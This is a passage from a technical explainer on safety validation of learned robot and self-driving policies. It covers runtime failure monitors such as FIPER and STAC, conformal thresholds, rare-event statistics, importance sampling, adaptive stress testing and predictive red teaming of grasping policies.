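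This doesn't prove that the June update failed. The update may have prevented many incidents between June and November, and Waymo's published count of incidents after the update starts only on 1 October. Without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly, nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars' failure rate rose or fell.

Road authorities plan most construction in advance, so Waymo can send its cars notice of a closed ramp before they reach it. But police can start a traffic break or begin directing traffic at an intersection without notice. The car then has to identify what is happening from its sensor data, often within a few seconds.

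## Predicting a failure while the policy is running

A runtime monitor watches a running policy and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, so that a backup can take over. The simplest kind raises an alarm whenever an observation looks unlike the training data. This works poorly because policies handle many new situations and also fail in familiar ones.

In one test in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, a simulated robot had to push a T-shaped block into a target position. It succeeded in 40% of 150 attempts with the usual blocks and in 29% of 150 attempts with blocks of unfamiliar shapes and sizes. Even a monitor that flagged every unfamiliar block and no usual ones would raise about 44 false alarms. It would also miss the 90 failures with the usual blocks, out of roughly 197 in total.

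The paper's own monitor, FIPER, also checks whether the policy's choice of action is uncertain. It raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the choice of action is uncertain.

### Measuring strangeness and indecision

To measure strangeness, FIPER uses random network distillation, which involves two neural networks. The first, $g$, has random internal numbers that never change, so it turns each observation into an arbitrary list of numbers. The second, $f$, learns to reproduce these lists for observations from successful runs. It does this well for similar observations but badly for unfamiliar ones, which it never practised on. The strangeness score for an observation $O_t$ is the distance between the two outputs:

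$$s(O_t) = \lVert f(O_t) - g(O_t) \rVert.$$

Both networks receive the policy's internal summary of the image instead of the image itself. This summary tends to leave out details that don't matter to the policy, such as visual noise.

The indecision score is called action-chunk entropy. Since the policies that FIPER monitors can produce different action chunks from the same observation, it generates between 30 and 256 chunks at once, depending on the task. For each future step, it divides the space around the robot's hand into cells and counts how many chunks put the hand in each one. If a share $p_c$ of the chunks lands in cell $c$, the entropy for that step is

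$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

and the score is the sum over all steps in the chunk.

If 32 chunks all put the hand in the same cell, the entropy is 0. If 16 pass to the left of an obstacle and 16 to the right, it is 1. If they are spread evenly over eight cells, it is 3. The distance between the chunks would be a worse measure, because two good routes around an obstacle can be far apart.

At each run of the policy, FIPER does the following:

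1. It calculates both scores.
2. It adds up each score over a window of recent runs of the policy, so that one odd image doesn't cause an alarm.
3. It compares each sum with a threshold based on successful attempts.
4. It raises an alarm if both sums are above their thresholds.

### How well FIPER predicts failures

The researchers tested FIPER on five tasks. Three were simulated: pushing blocks into boxes of the same color, moving a block to a target area, and pushing the T-shaped block. The other two, done on real robots, were folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. The researchers used 50 successful attempts to set up the monitor for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, then tested it on 1,500 simulated and 40 real attempts.

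They compared it with four other monitors. PCA-kmeans and logpZO measure how far an observation is from familiar ones. RND-A applies random network distillation to actions, and STAC checks whether successive plans agree. These are the averages over the five tasks:

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes without a false alarm | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 99% | 24% | 61% | 0.09 |
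| logpZO | 55% | 84% | 69% | 0.35 |
| RND-A | 43% | 80% | 62% | 0.34 |
| STAC | 52% | 83% | 68% | 0.42 |
| FIPER, strangeness only | 89% | 45% | 67% | 0.18 |
| FIPER, indecision only | 92% | 56% | 74% | 0.25 |
| FIPER, both | 92% | 65% | 78% | 0.30 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it. Detection time is how far into the task's maximum length the alarm came, averaged over the failures the monitor caught. PCA-kmeans is fastest only because it raises an alarm in most attempts, including successful ones.

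FIPER's accuracy varied from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing the chair, though the chair test had only 20 attempts. The researchers chose each monitor's window and type of threshold based on its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

A false-alarm rate of 35% would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If a robot made 100 attempts, of which 90 would succeed, a monitor with FIPER's average rates would catch about 9 of the 10 failures but also raise about 32 false alarms. More than three-quarters of its alarms would be false. The false-alarm rate in ordinary use would probably be lower than 35%, because most of the test attempts involved altered objects or starting positions.

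Requiring both scores reduces false alarms. When either score could trigger the alarm, with the same type of threshold, FIPER caught every failure but raised an alarm in 95% of successful attempts. The researchers suggest that frequent false alarms may be acceptable for a robot that assists a surgeon, but not in a warehouse where a person has to check each one.

### Setting a threshold that limits false alarms

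Conformal prediction is a way of setting a threshold from past samples so that its error rate is bounded. The version called split conformal prediction goes like this:

1. Collect $M$ successful attempts that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Record the highest score in each attempt.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, $\delta$.
4. Sort the recorded scores from smallest to largest, and use the one in position $k$ as the threshold, where

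$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 50 successful attempts and a target of 10%, $51 \times 0.9 = 45.9$, so the threshold is the 46th smallest score.

This works because a new successful attempt, if it resembles the others, is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it takes one of the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%. This is an average over all possible sets of 50 attempts. For one particular set, the actual false-alarm rate could easily be 6% or 14%.

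Guaranteeing a lower false-alarm rate takes more data. With 10 successful attempts, even setting the threshold at the highest score only guarantees a rate of at most 1/11, or 9.1%. A 5% guarantee needs at least 19 successful attempts. FIPER averages its results over targets from 1% to 10%, but its two real tasks had 10 attempts each, too few to guarantee most of those targets.

The bound also doesn't limit missed failures. A monitor that raised an alarm on a random 10% of attempts would meet the same 10% target but catch only about 10% of failures. Bounding missed failures would require a sample of failed attempts, which can be dangerous to collect and may not include the kinds of failure that occur later.

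FIPER's best results come from a threshold that has no guarantee at all. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* compares three types:

| Threshold | Guarantee | Failures caught | False alarms in successful attempts | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Band around the usual course of the score | Yes | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Separate limit for each moment | No | 92% | 35% | 0.30 |

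The last type causes so many false alarms because its limit is right 95% of the time at each moment, and a successful attempt has many moments in which to cross it. The guaranteed thresholds avoid this because they are set for the whole attempt, but they have to be higher, so the score takes longer to reach them. On a 24-second task, the difference between 0.30 and 0.47 of the task's length would be about four seconds.

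### When new attempts don't resemble the old ones

Even the two guaranteed thresholds caused false alarms in more than 10% of successful attempts. This is probably because the guarantee covers only attempts like those used to set the threshold, and most tests involved altered conditions. The researchers also used the same attempts to train the strangeness score and set its threshold, which violates the first step of the procedure.

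*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists ordinary conditions that can void the guaranteed limit on false alarms on a working robot, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and operators who change their behavior. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold in unfamiliar conditions, where people most need a reliable alarm. A change of pace can also cause false alarms if the alarm threshold varies with time. For example, if a policy grasps an object only on its second try, every later step happens later than usual and may be flagged as abnormal. An engineer who speeds up a robot would probably have to recalibrate these thresholds.

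Adaptive conformal inference responds by changing the threshold during use. Suppose a controller predicts how far the robot will be from an obstacle and adds a safety margin based on its past prediction errors. A number $\alpha_k$ sets the share of past errors that may exceed the margin, so lowering it widens the margin. After each step, the controller compares its prediction with what happened and updates

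$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + \gamma(\alpha - e_k).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ sets how quickly $\alpha_k$ adjusts, and $e_k$ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, an error outside the margin lowers $\alpha_k$ by 0.045, and an error within it raises $\alpha_k$ by 0.005. Nine errors within the margin therefore offset one outside it, so over time about 10% of errors exceed the margin, even if conditions change.

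This guarantee covers only the long-run average. Just after a sudden change, the margin may be too small many times in a row. The update also treats a near miss and a disaster alike, which Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call "severity-blindness". They replace $e_k$ with

$$L_k = e_k\,(1 + \beta c_k),$$

where $c_k$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how badly the system broke its safety limit, and $\beta$ sets how much this matters. With $\beta = 4$ and $c_k = 0.5$, an error outside the margin lowers $\alpha_k$ by 0.145, about three times as much as before. In their experiments, this version broke the safety limit less often and less severely than the standard one.

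Adaptive methods suit quantities that the system can check a moment later, such as distance. They are harder to use for predicting whether a whole task will fail, because the outcome is known only at the end. If an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded.

### Preparing the monitor for likely changes

Designers can also add expected changes to the data before deploying the robot. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language-action models. It builds on an earlier monitor called SAFE, in which a small network estimates the risk of failure at each step from the policy's internal activity. SAFE learns from attempts that people have labeled as successes or failures, and it sets its threshold using conformal prediction.

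SAFECAST adds contrast sets, which are versions of a familiar task with a small, deliberate change. The researchers placed distracting objects in the scene, reworded the instruction, or did both. They then ran the policy on these versions and used the new attempts to train the risk network and set its threshold.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. A perfect monitor scores 1. "Always alarm" means treating every attempt as a failure.

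| Policy and setting | Always alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| $\pi_0$, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST had a higher F1 score than SAFE in every setting, but with $\pi_0$ on the real robot it scored lower than an alarm that always sounds. A constant alarm gets a misleadingly high F1 score when most attempts fail, because F1 doesn't count the successes during which an alarm correctly stays silent. SAFECAST's risk scores also separated failures from successes better than SAFE's in all four settings. Still, a score of 0.54 is far too low for a dependable alarm. The real tests were harder than the simulated ones because they included new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

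Changing both the scene and the instruction worked better than changing only one. In simulation with OpenVLA, the best F1 rose from 0.92 with visual changes alone to 0.96 with both. However, Rajaprakash and colleagues note that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee, and that the monitor may still do badly after a change that the contrast sets don't cover. Varied training of the policy itself has the same limitation.

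### Checking for consistency and progress

Agia looks for two kinds of failure that don't depend on unusual observations. In the first, the robot behaves erratically, for example by switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In the second, it behaves steadily but makes no progress on its task.

STAC, one of the monitors in the comparison with FIPER, detects erratic behavior. If a policy plans 16 actions and executes eight before it plans again, the last eight actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. STAC generates many versions of each plan and measures how much the old versions differ from the new ones over these shared moments. It adds up the differences from the start of the attempt and raises an alarm when the total is higher than in 95% of successful attempts.

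In a simulated task, two robots had to close a box with three lids within 24 seconds. When the box had an unfamiliar size, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time. STAC detected 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 93% of the successes. Three monitors that measured only how unfamiliar the images looked raised an alarm in all of these successes.

STAC can't detect a policy that is consistently wrong. It caught only 44% of failures in tests where most were of this kind. In one example, the robot let go of a cloth before it reached the object it was meant to cover. Agia therefore added a vision-language model that receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot will finish. Together, the two monitors caught 93% of these failures, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. When the model received only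 a single image instead of the video in the box test, it classified every successful attempt as a failure.

The real chair-pushing task had ten successful and ten failed attempts. STAC detected eight of the failures, the vision-language model detected nine, and the two together detected all ten but raised one false alarm.

Agia reports a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC on the T-shaped block, but FIPER measured 71% on attempts from Agia's dataset. FIPER added up STAC's score over a recent window instead of from the start of the attempt. In FIPER's tests, adding from the start improved accuracy mainly because failed attempts last longer and so reach a higher total. Part of STAC's original success may therefore come from detecting that an attempt has gone on too long, which a timer could also do.

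### What data each monitor needs

| Monitor | Data to set it up | What it reads during use |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 10 to 50 successful attempts | Policy's summary of the image, many sampled plans |
| STAC | 10 to 50 successful attempts | Many sampled plans |
| Agia's progress monitor | A task description, sometimes with example images or video | Camera video |
| SAFECAST | Successful and failed attempts, with and without deliberate changes | Policy's internal activity |
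| ReAP | Successful and failed attempts | Camera images, the next planned actions |

Failed attempts on a real robot are expensive. Rajaprakash and colleagues used 148 labeled real attempts, 102 of them failures, to train the monitor for $\pi_0$ and set its threshold. That many failures is reasonable for putting cubes into bowls but not for handling glass or working near people. They found that a monitor trained in simulation, with only its threshold set from real attempts, did better than one that used the smaller real dataset for both training and setting the threshold.

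Training a monitor on examples of failure can lead to earlier alarms, but does not always do so. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained one network to recognize failure from camera images and a second to predict the first network's output after the robot executes its next planned actions. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted output indicates failure. They compared it with FIPER and several other monitors on ten long LIBERO tasks, counting the detection time of a missed failure as 1.

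With the policy OpenVLA, ReAP's average detection time was 0.33, compared with 0.81 for FIPER, but FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy (81% against 77%). With $\pi_0$, both had a balanced accuracy of about 87%, and the average detection time was 0.40 for ReAP and 0.52 for FIPER. Plain random network distillation, which learns only from successes, did about as well as ReAP in the $\pi_0$ test, with a balanced accuracy of 87% and a detection time of 0.41. Novelty alone can evidently be a good warning sign of failure when the two coincide, as they probably did in that test.

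### Whether the alarm comes early enough

An alarm is useful only if the backup can still prevent the harm. Let $t_{\text{sign}}$ be the moment when the first detectable sign appears, $m$ the time the monitor takes to turn it into an alarm, $b$ the time the backup needs, and $t_{\text{harm}}$ the moment of harm. The condition is

$$t_{\text{sign}} + m + b \le t_{\text{harm}}.$$

Suppose an arm is carrying a glass at 0.5 m/s and will hit a shelf 6 seconds into the task. The backup is a brake that slows the arm by 1 m/s every second, so it needs 0.5 seconds to stop it. The monitor checks the robot every 0.4 seconds and takes 0.1 seconds to compute. In the worst case, the sign appears just after a check, so $m$ is $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$ seconds. The sign must appear by $6 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 5$ seconds. If the backup is instead a person who needs 5 seconds to take over, the sign must appear within the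 first half second. A monitor that adds up scores over a window may need several checks to reach its threshold, which makes $m$ longer.

Published detection times don't show whether monitors meet this condition, because they measure the time from the start of the attempt to the alarm, not from the alarm to the harm. In the box-closing test with unfamiliar boxes, STAC raised its alarm after 14.7 seconds on average, 9.3 seconds before the time limit. That would be plenty of time to brake if the harm came only at the time limit, but the policy often failed because a robot hit the box or one of its lids, which could have happened well before then, or even before the alarm. Agia describes the method as detecting failures as they occur, not predicting them.

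The papers also calculate detection times differently. ReAP's figures include missed failures, while FIPER's don't. Liu and colleagues divide the detection time by the length of the attempt, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) divides it by the length of the longest attempt at the task. A detection time of 0.3 can therefore mean different things in different papers.

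A monitor's average lead time can also mislead. If half of its alarms come 4 seconds before the harm and half come at the moment of harm, the average lead is 2 seconds, but a backup that needs 1 second prevents only half of the harm. A better measure would be the share of failures for which the alarm came at least $b$ seconds early, where $b$ is the time the backup needs. To calculate it, someone would have to mark the moment in each failed attempt when harm became unavoidable. Training ReAP avoids this work because its labels record only whether each attempt succeeded.

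*ActProbe* (2026) comes closer to measuring lead time. It describes a monitor that uses only the policy's planned actions and raises alarms before people can recognize the failure from the images. This suggests that some failures are predictable, but the alarm could still come too late to prevent them. For example, a badly gripped glass may already be certain to fall before it looks wrong.

### The cost of running the monitor

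The monitor's own computing time counts toward $m$, and it varies widely. When Agia tested GPT-4o over the internet, the model took an average of 14 seconds to respond to a video. Agia argues that this delay is acceptable when a robot is only failing to make progress, and uses STAC to detect urgent failures. Newer models may be faster, but even a few seconds would be too long for the arm carrying the glass.

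FIPER and STAC generate dozens or hundreds of plans where the policy needs only one. A powerful graphics card can compute many of them in parallel, and FIPER reports little extra computation on its tasks, which were run on a desktop computer with such a card. It warns that this could be difficult on a mobile robot with a weaker computer. FIPER was also tested only on policies trained for a single task, and generating many plans with a large vision-language-action model would take more computation. SAFECAST's small network needs only one plan because it reads activity that the policy has already computed, but this requires access to the policy's internals.

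If the monitor and the policy share a graphics card, the monitor can slow the policy down. When objects are moving, the added delay could cause some of the failures the monitor is supposed to predict.

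## Testing for rare failures before deployment

A runtime monitor can only help once a policy is in use. Before that, developers need to know how often the policy will fail, and a run of successful tests tells them less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of passing $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

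$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 200 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1.5%. At that rate, a robot that handles 1,000 items a day would fail about 15 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure would raise the bound by more than half. The trials must also resemble the conditions of use, because 200 runs with the same cup in the same place are weak evidence about how the robot will handle a different cup.

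### How many miles would be enough

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

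Other questions take more miles, and injuries and crashes take fewer because they are more common:

| Goal (95% confidence) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

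The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement if it exists.

Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. That exceeds the 161 million needed for injuries, and Waymo's record does show a large reduction in injury crashes. For deaths, it falls just short of the 275 million that would be enough if nobody had died, and one death would raise that requirement to about 435 million. However, the 11 billion figure assumes a modest improvement. If the cars cut deaths by 80%, about as much as they cut injury crashes, roughly 580 million miles would be enough, about twice what Waymo had driven. The right benchmark for city streets would also differ from the national death rate.

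Waymo's mileage record doesn't help much before deployment, since Waymo drove most of the miles on roads the public was already using. The miles also come from many versions of the software, and a new version could be worse than the average of the old ones. Developers therefore look for failures in simulation, where they can make dangerous events happen more often.

### Making rare events common

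Importance sampling is a statistical method that does this and then corrects for it. Let $x$ be everything the other road users do in one test. Let $P(x)$ be its probability in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction is a weight. If the test makes an event a thousand times more common, each resulting crash counts for a thousandth.

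Suppose a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 10,000, the car hits 5% of them, and it never crashes otherwise. The true crash rate is 5 per million trips. Simulating 10,000 ordinary trips would probably produce no crash at all. If the pedestrian steps out on half of the simulated trips instead, 10,000 trips produce about 250 crashes. Each has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimate is

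$$\frac{250 \times 0.0002}{10{,}000} = 0.000005,$$

which is the right answer. Ordinary simulation would need 50 million trips to produce as many crashes.

The method is harder to use when a test involves many decisions, because the weights for each decision multiply. If a simulator changes the probability of 1,000 small decisions by 1% each, the combined weight can reach about 20,000, and a few heavily weighted crashes then dominate the estimate. A good test therefore changes traffic only at the moments that affect whether a crash happens.

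### Searching for the likeliest failure

To fix a system, a developer needs examples of its failures more than a failure rate. Adaptive stress testing searches for these examples by training a program, called the adversary, to make the system fail in a simulator. The adversary controls the simulator's chance events, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles.

Almost any system fails if the events are extreme enough. An oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore reward the adversary for finding failures that are likely:

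- At each step, it receives $\log p(x \mid s)$, the logarithm of the probability of the event $x$ it chose in state $s$.
- If the simulation ends in a failure, it receives a large bonus.
- If the simulation ends without one, it loses an amount equal to the miss distance, such as how far apart two aircraft were at their closest.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Three events with a probability of 0.1 each have a combined probability of 0.001, so the adversary chooses them over a single event with a probability of 0.0001. The miss distance guides the search until it finds a failure.

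Lee and colleagues first used the method on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They could run a prototype of the system but couldn't see its internal state. Their adversary was a tree search that controlled the simulator's random numbers. In 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, it found 18 in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time.

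Delay caused several of these failures. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to the first instruction. In one encounter, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. The instruction to reverse came too late because it took another three seconds to have any effect.

The 18% doesn't measure how often the system would fail in normal flight, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near-collision and many of the failures needed manoeuvres that pilots almost never make. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the system is safe, since it may have missed one.

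Lee and colleagues also searched for cases in which one system failed and another didn't. In 2,700 starting encounters, they found 10 in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, succeeded. When they searched for the reverse, they found 22. This kind of comparison would suit learned policies well, because retraining can fix one failure and introduce another. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and used deep reinforcement learning for the adversary. This found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and took less computation.

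### Training traffic to be dangerous at the right moment

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combines a trained adversary with importance sampling. A neural network learns when a nearby car should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability. The traffic behaves normally at all other times, and importance weights correct for the changed probabilities.

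Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task, in which the network only had to cause crashes. Almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so the few useful moments had little effect on training. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the rest together. It keeps a moment if a rough calculation shows that a crash could follow within, for example, a second. In the simpler task, this removed 99.3% of time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes.

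For the full task, the training penalizes crashes with large weights, since these make the estimate unreliable. Feng and colleagues then counted how many tests they needed to measure the crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
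| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The short highway result is the best supported because Feng and colleagues checked it against 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, which gave a crash rate of about 1 in 6 million. The trained traffic caused a crash in 1 of every 310 tests, and after weighting, the estimate matched the ordinary rate. Nobody could drive a real car through 25 million tests, so the track figures compare a measurement with a calculation. The acceleration also counts only the tests, not the computing time spent training the traffic.

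### Newer tests for driving

Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, who also worked on the 2023 study, has since built a larger testing scheme around this idea with colleagues. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests. One is similar to a driving exam with set situations, and in the other the car drives through continuous traffic that is sometimes dangerous. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to Autoware, an open-source driving program, in a simulation of Michigan's test town.

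Autoware passed 6 of the 14 parts of the exam. It hit nobody in 50 cases where a pedestrian used a crosswalk, but it had a collision in 79% of cases where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. In continuous traffic, it crashed about once every 330 miles, or 1,000 times as often as a human driver. At that rate, 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would produce about 30 crashes, enough to measure the crash rate easily. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method would measure a car as safe as a human driver.

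The continuous test was more useful for finding faults that nobody had listed in advance. At a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around an entering car and then got stuck, but only when the two cars were in particular relative positions. Liu and colleagues reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. In another case, Autoware stopped at a green light because it predicted that another car would run a red light.

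The roundabout fault also shows a weakness in the exam. Liu and colleagues certify a skill from a limited number of cases by assuming that a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones. This is reasonable for smooth changes in speed or distance, but a fault that occurs only in a particular arrangement of cars can lie between two passed cases. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones was a similar fault.

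A real Tesla also passed all ten cases in a small version of the exam. Even if those cases had been a random sample of such situations, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would still be 26%.

Other researchers now generate dangerous situations with diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a method that learns from natural driving data, then steers the generated scenes towards higher risk while keeping them within traffic rules and physical limits. These constraints make the car less likely to fail a test because of a situation that could never happen.

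*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies the idea to sensor errors. Given the positions of two cars at an intersection, its model generates a sequence of errors that may make the self-driving car collide. In the vast majority of situations tested, it produced failures more often than the cross-entropy method, an older technique that repeatedly adjusts its sampling towards the worst cases so far. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) made such a model fast enough to run while the car drives, so the car can plan around the failures the model generates. In tests with only one other vehicle, the resulting planner failed less often than a standard car-following controller. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) notes that most evaluation methods have dealt with simple situations,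 such as following a car or changing lanes, and that they become less efficient as the number of road users grows.

### Forecasting failures from edited pictures

Robot arms pose a different problem, because building an accurate simulation of a new kitchen or workshop can take months. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, avoid the simulator. Their method, RoboART, forecasts how well a policy will work in a changed scene without running the robot there:

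1. Take camera images from the start of ordinary attempts.
2. Have an image generator edit them, for example by adding a person near the table or making the light blue. A second model checks that the edit is right.
3. Measure how far the policy's internal summary of each edited image is from those of ordinary images.
4. Flag the images beyond a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of ordinary images flagged equals the policy's ordinary failure rate.
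5. Predict that the success rate in the changed scene is 1 minus the share of edited images flagged.

If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold flags 35% of ordinary images. If it flags 90% of the images with a raised table, the predicted success rate there is 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the forecasts on two grasping policies and 12 changes to the scene, with more than 500 trials on a real robot. The average difference between predicted and real success rates was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. With about 20 real trials per change, chance alone would produce an average difference of up to about 0.09. Chance could therefore explain nearly all of the first difference, while the second probably includes some errors in the forecasts.

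The forecasts also ranked the changes fairly well. For the first policy, RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table's height would lower the success rate far more than having a person stand nearby. The real success rate fell from about 65% to 10% with the changed table and hardly changed with the person nearby. The researchers then collected about 100 new demonstrations for each of the three changes predicted to hurt performance most. Further training on these demonstrations made the policy two to seven times as successful under those changes, and two to five times as successful under other lighting and backgrounds.

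This method is useful for deciding what data to collect next, but it can't find rare failures. An average error of 0.10 is far too large to distinguish a policy that fails once in 1,000 attempts from one that fails once in 50. The method also treats unfamiliar scenes as failures, although the tests of runtime monitors showed that policies handle many of them.

### What the simulator leaves out

A search can find only events that the simulator can produce. Feng and colleagues varied the roads and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather. The 2026 tests of Autoware simulated daytime driving in dry weather at up to 30 miles an hour. Such simulations would be unlikely to reveal that a car drives between the cones of a closed lane, as Waymo's did, unless someone had thought to include cones.

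The Autoware tests also skipped perception. The program received the true positions of all other road users, so the tests couldn't show whether its sensors would miss a pedestrian. RoboART, by contrast, detects only changes that are visible in the image, so it would miss a cup that looks the same but weighs three times as much.

Wrong frequencies are harder to notice, because the test still gives a precise answer. In the earlier example, suppose pedestrians actually step out on one trip in 1,000, not the assumed one in 10,000. The weights would then be ten times too small, and so would the estimated crash rate. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased because on average it equals the crash rate in ordinary simulated traffic. Whether it also equals the rate on real roads depends on the simulator.

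Adaptive stress testing is less sensitive to errors in its probabilities. These errors may make it rank failures in the wrong order or miss an important one, but the failures it finds still occur in the simulator.

Liu and colleagues checked their simulator against crash records. Simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes resembled the real ones. The mistakes are also simple, with a driver overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. A stronger check would be to predict crashes in a city whose records weren't used in the adjustment, and to compare near misses, which are common enough to measure well.

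### Tests that stop the clock

Many simulators pause while the policy computes, so a slow policy scores as well as a fast one. Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing don't solve this problem, because they change what happens in the simulation but not whether it pauses. Even weeks of adversarial search could miss every crash caused by slow computation.

The ACAS X tests revealed failures caused by delay because Lee and colleagues had included the pilots' reaction time in the simulator. A tester could likewise simulate a policy's inference latency and let the adversary choose it at each step from measured values. The tester might then find, for example, that one slow response just as a car cuts in is a more likely cause of a crash than any extreme manoeuvre.

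Track tests with a real car run in real time, so they include some of the delay. But in the 2026 track test of Autoware, the car again received the true positions of the simulated traffic, so it probably responded sooner than it would have using its own sensors. RoboART uses only images from the start of an attempt, so it can't detect timing faults.

### Varying time pressure and novelty together

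Latency and unfamiliar conditions together may reduce reliability more than their separate effects suggest. A model that reasons before it acts may take longer in an unfamiliar situation. Methods that compensate for latency by predicting the next few moments may predict badly when an object moves in an unfamiliar way. VLALagBench's success model predicts the effect of latency from a few measurements, but Wen and colleagues fitted and tested it on familiar objects moving at constant speed.

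A good test would keep the simulated world running while the policy computes, include perception and any runtime monitor, and vary:

- the latency, including occasional long delays as well as the average
- the time between the first visible sign of danger and the moment of harm
- the novelty of the situation, from familiar to rare to wholly new
- whether the object or person changes course while the policy is computing

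Testing would also combine these conditions instead of changing them one at a time, since Fei and colleagues found that pairs of scene changes hurt performance more than expected from their separate effects.

Four latencies, four warning times, three levels of novelty and two kinds of movement make 96 combinations. At 200 trials each, that is 19,200 trials, which is feasible in simulation but not on most real robots. Testers could use simulation to find the worst combinations, then repeat a few of those on the real robot, along with some that looked safe in simulation. If the robot fails in the ones that looked safe, the simulator is missing something that causes failures. People who had no part in training the policy should design some of the unfamiliar situations, because developers tend to test for the same surprises they trained for.

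## Fixed emergency responses as a backup to a learned policy

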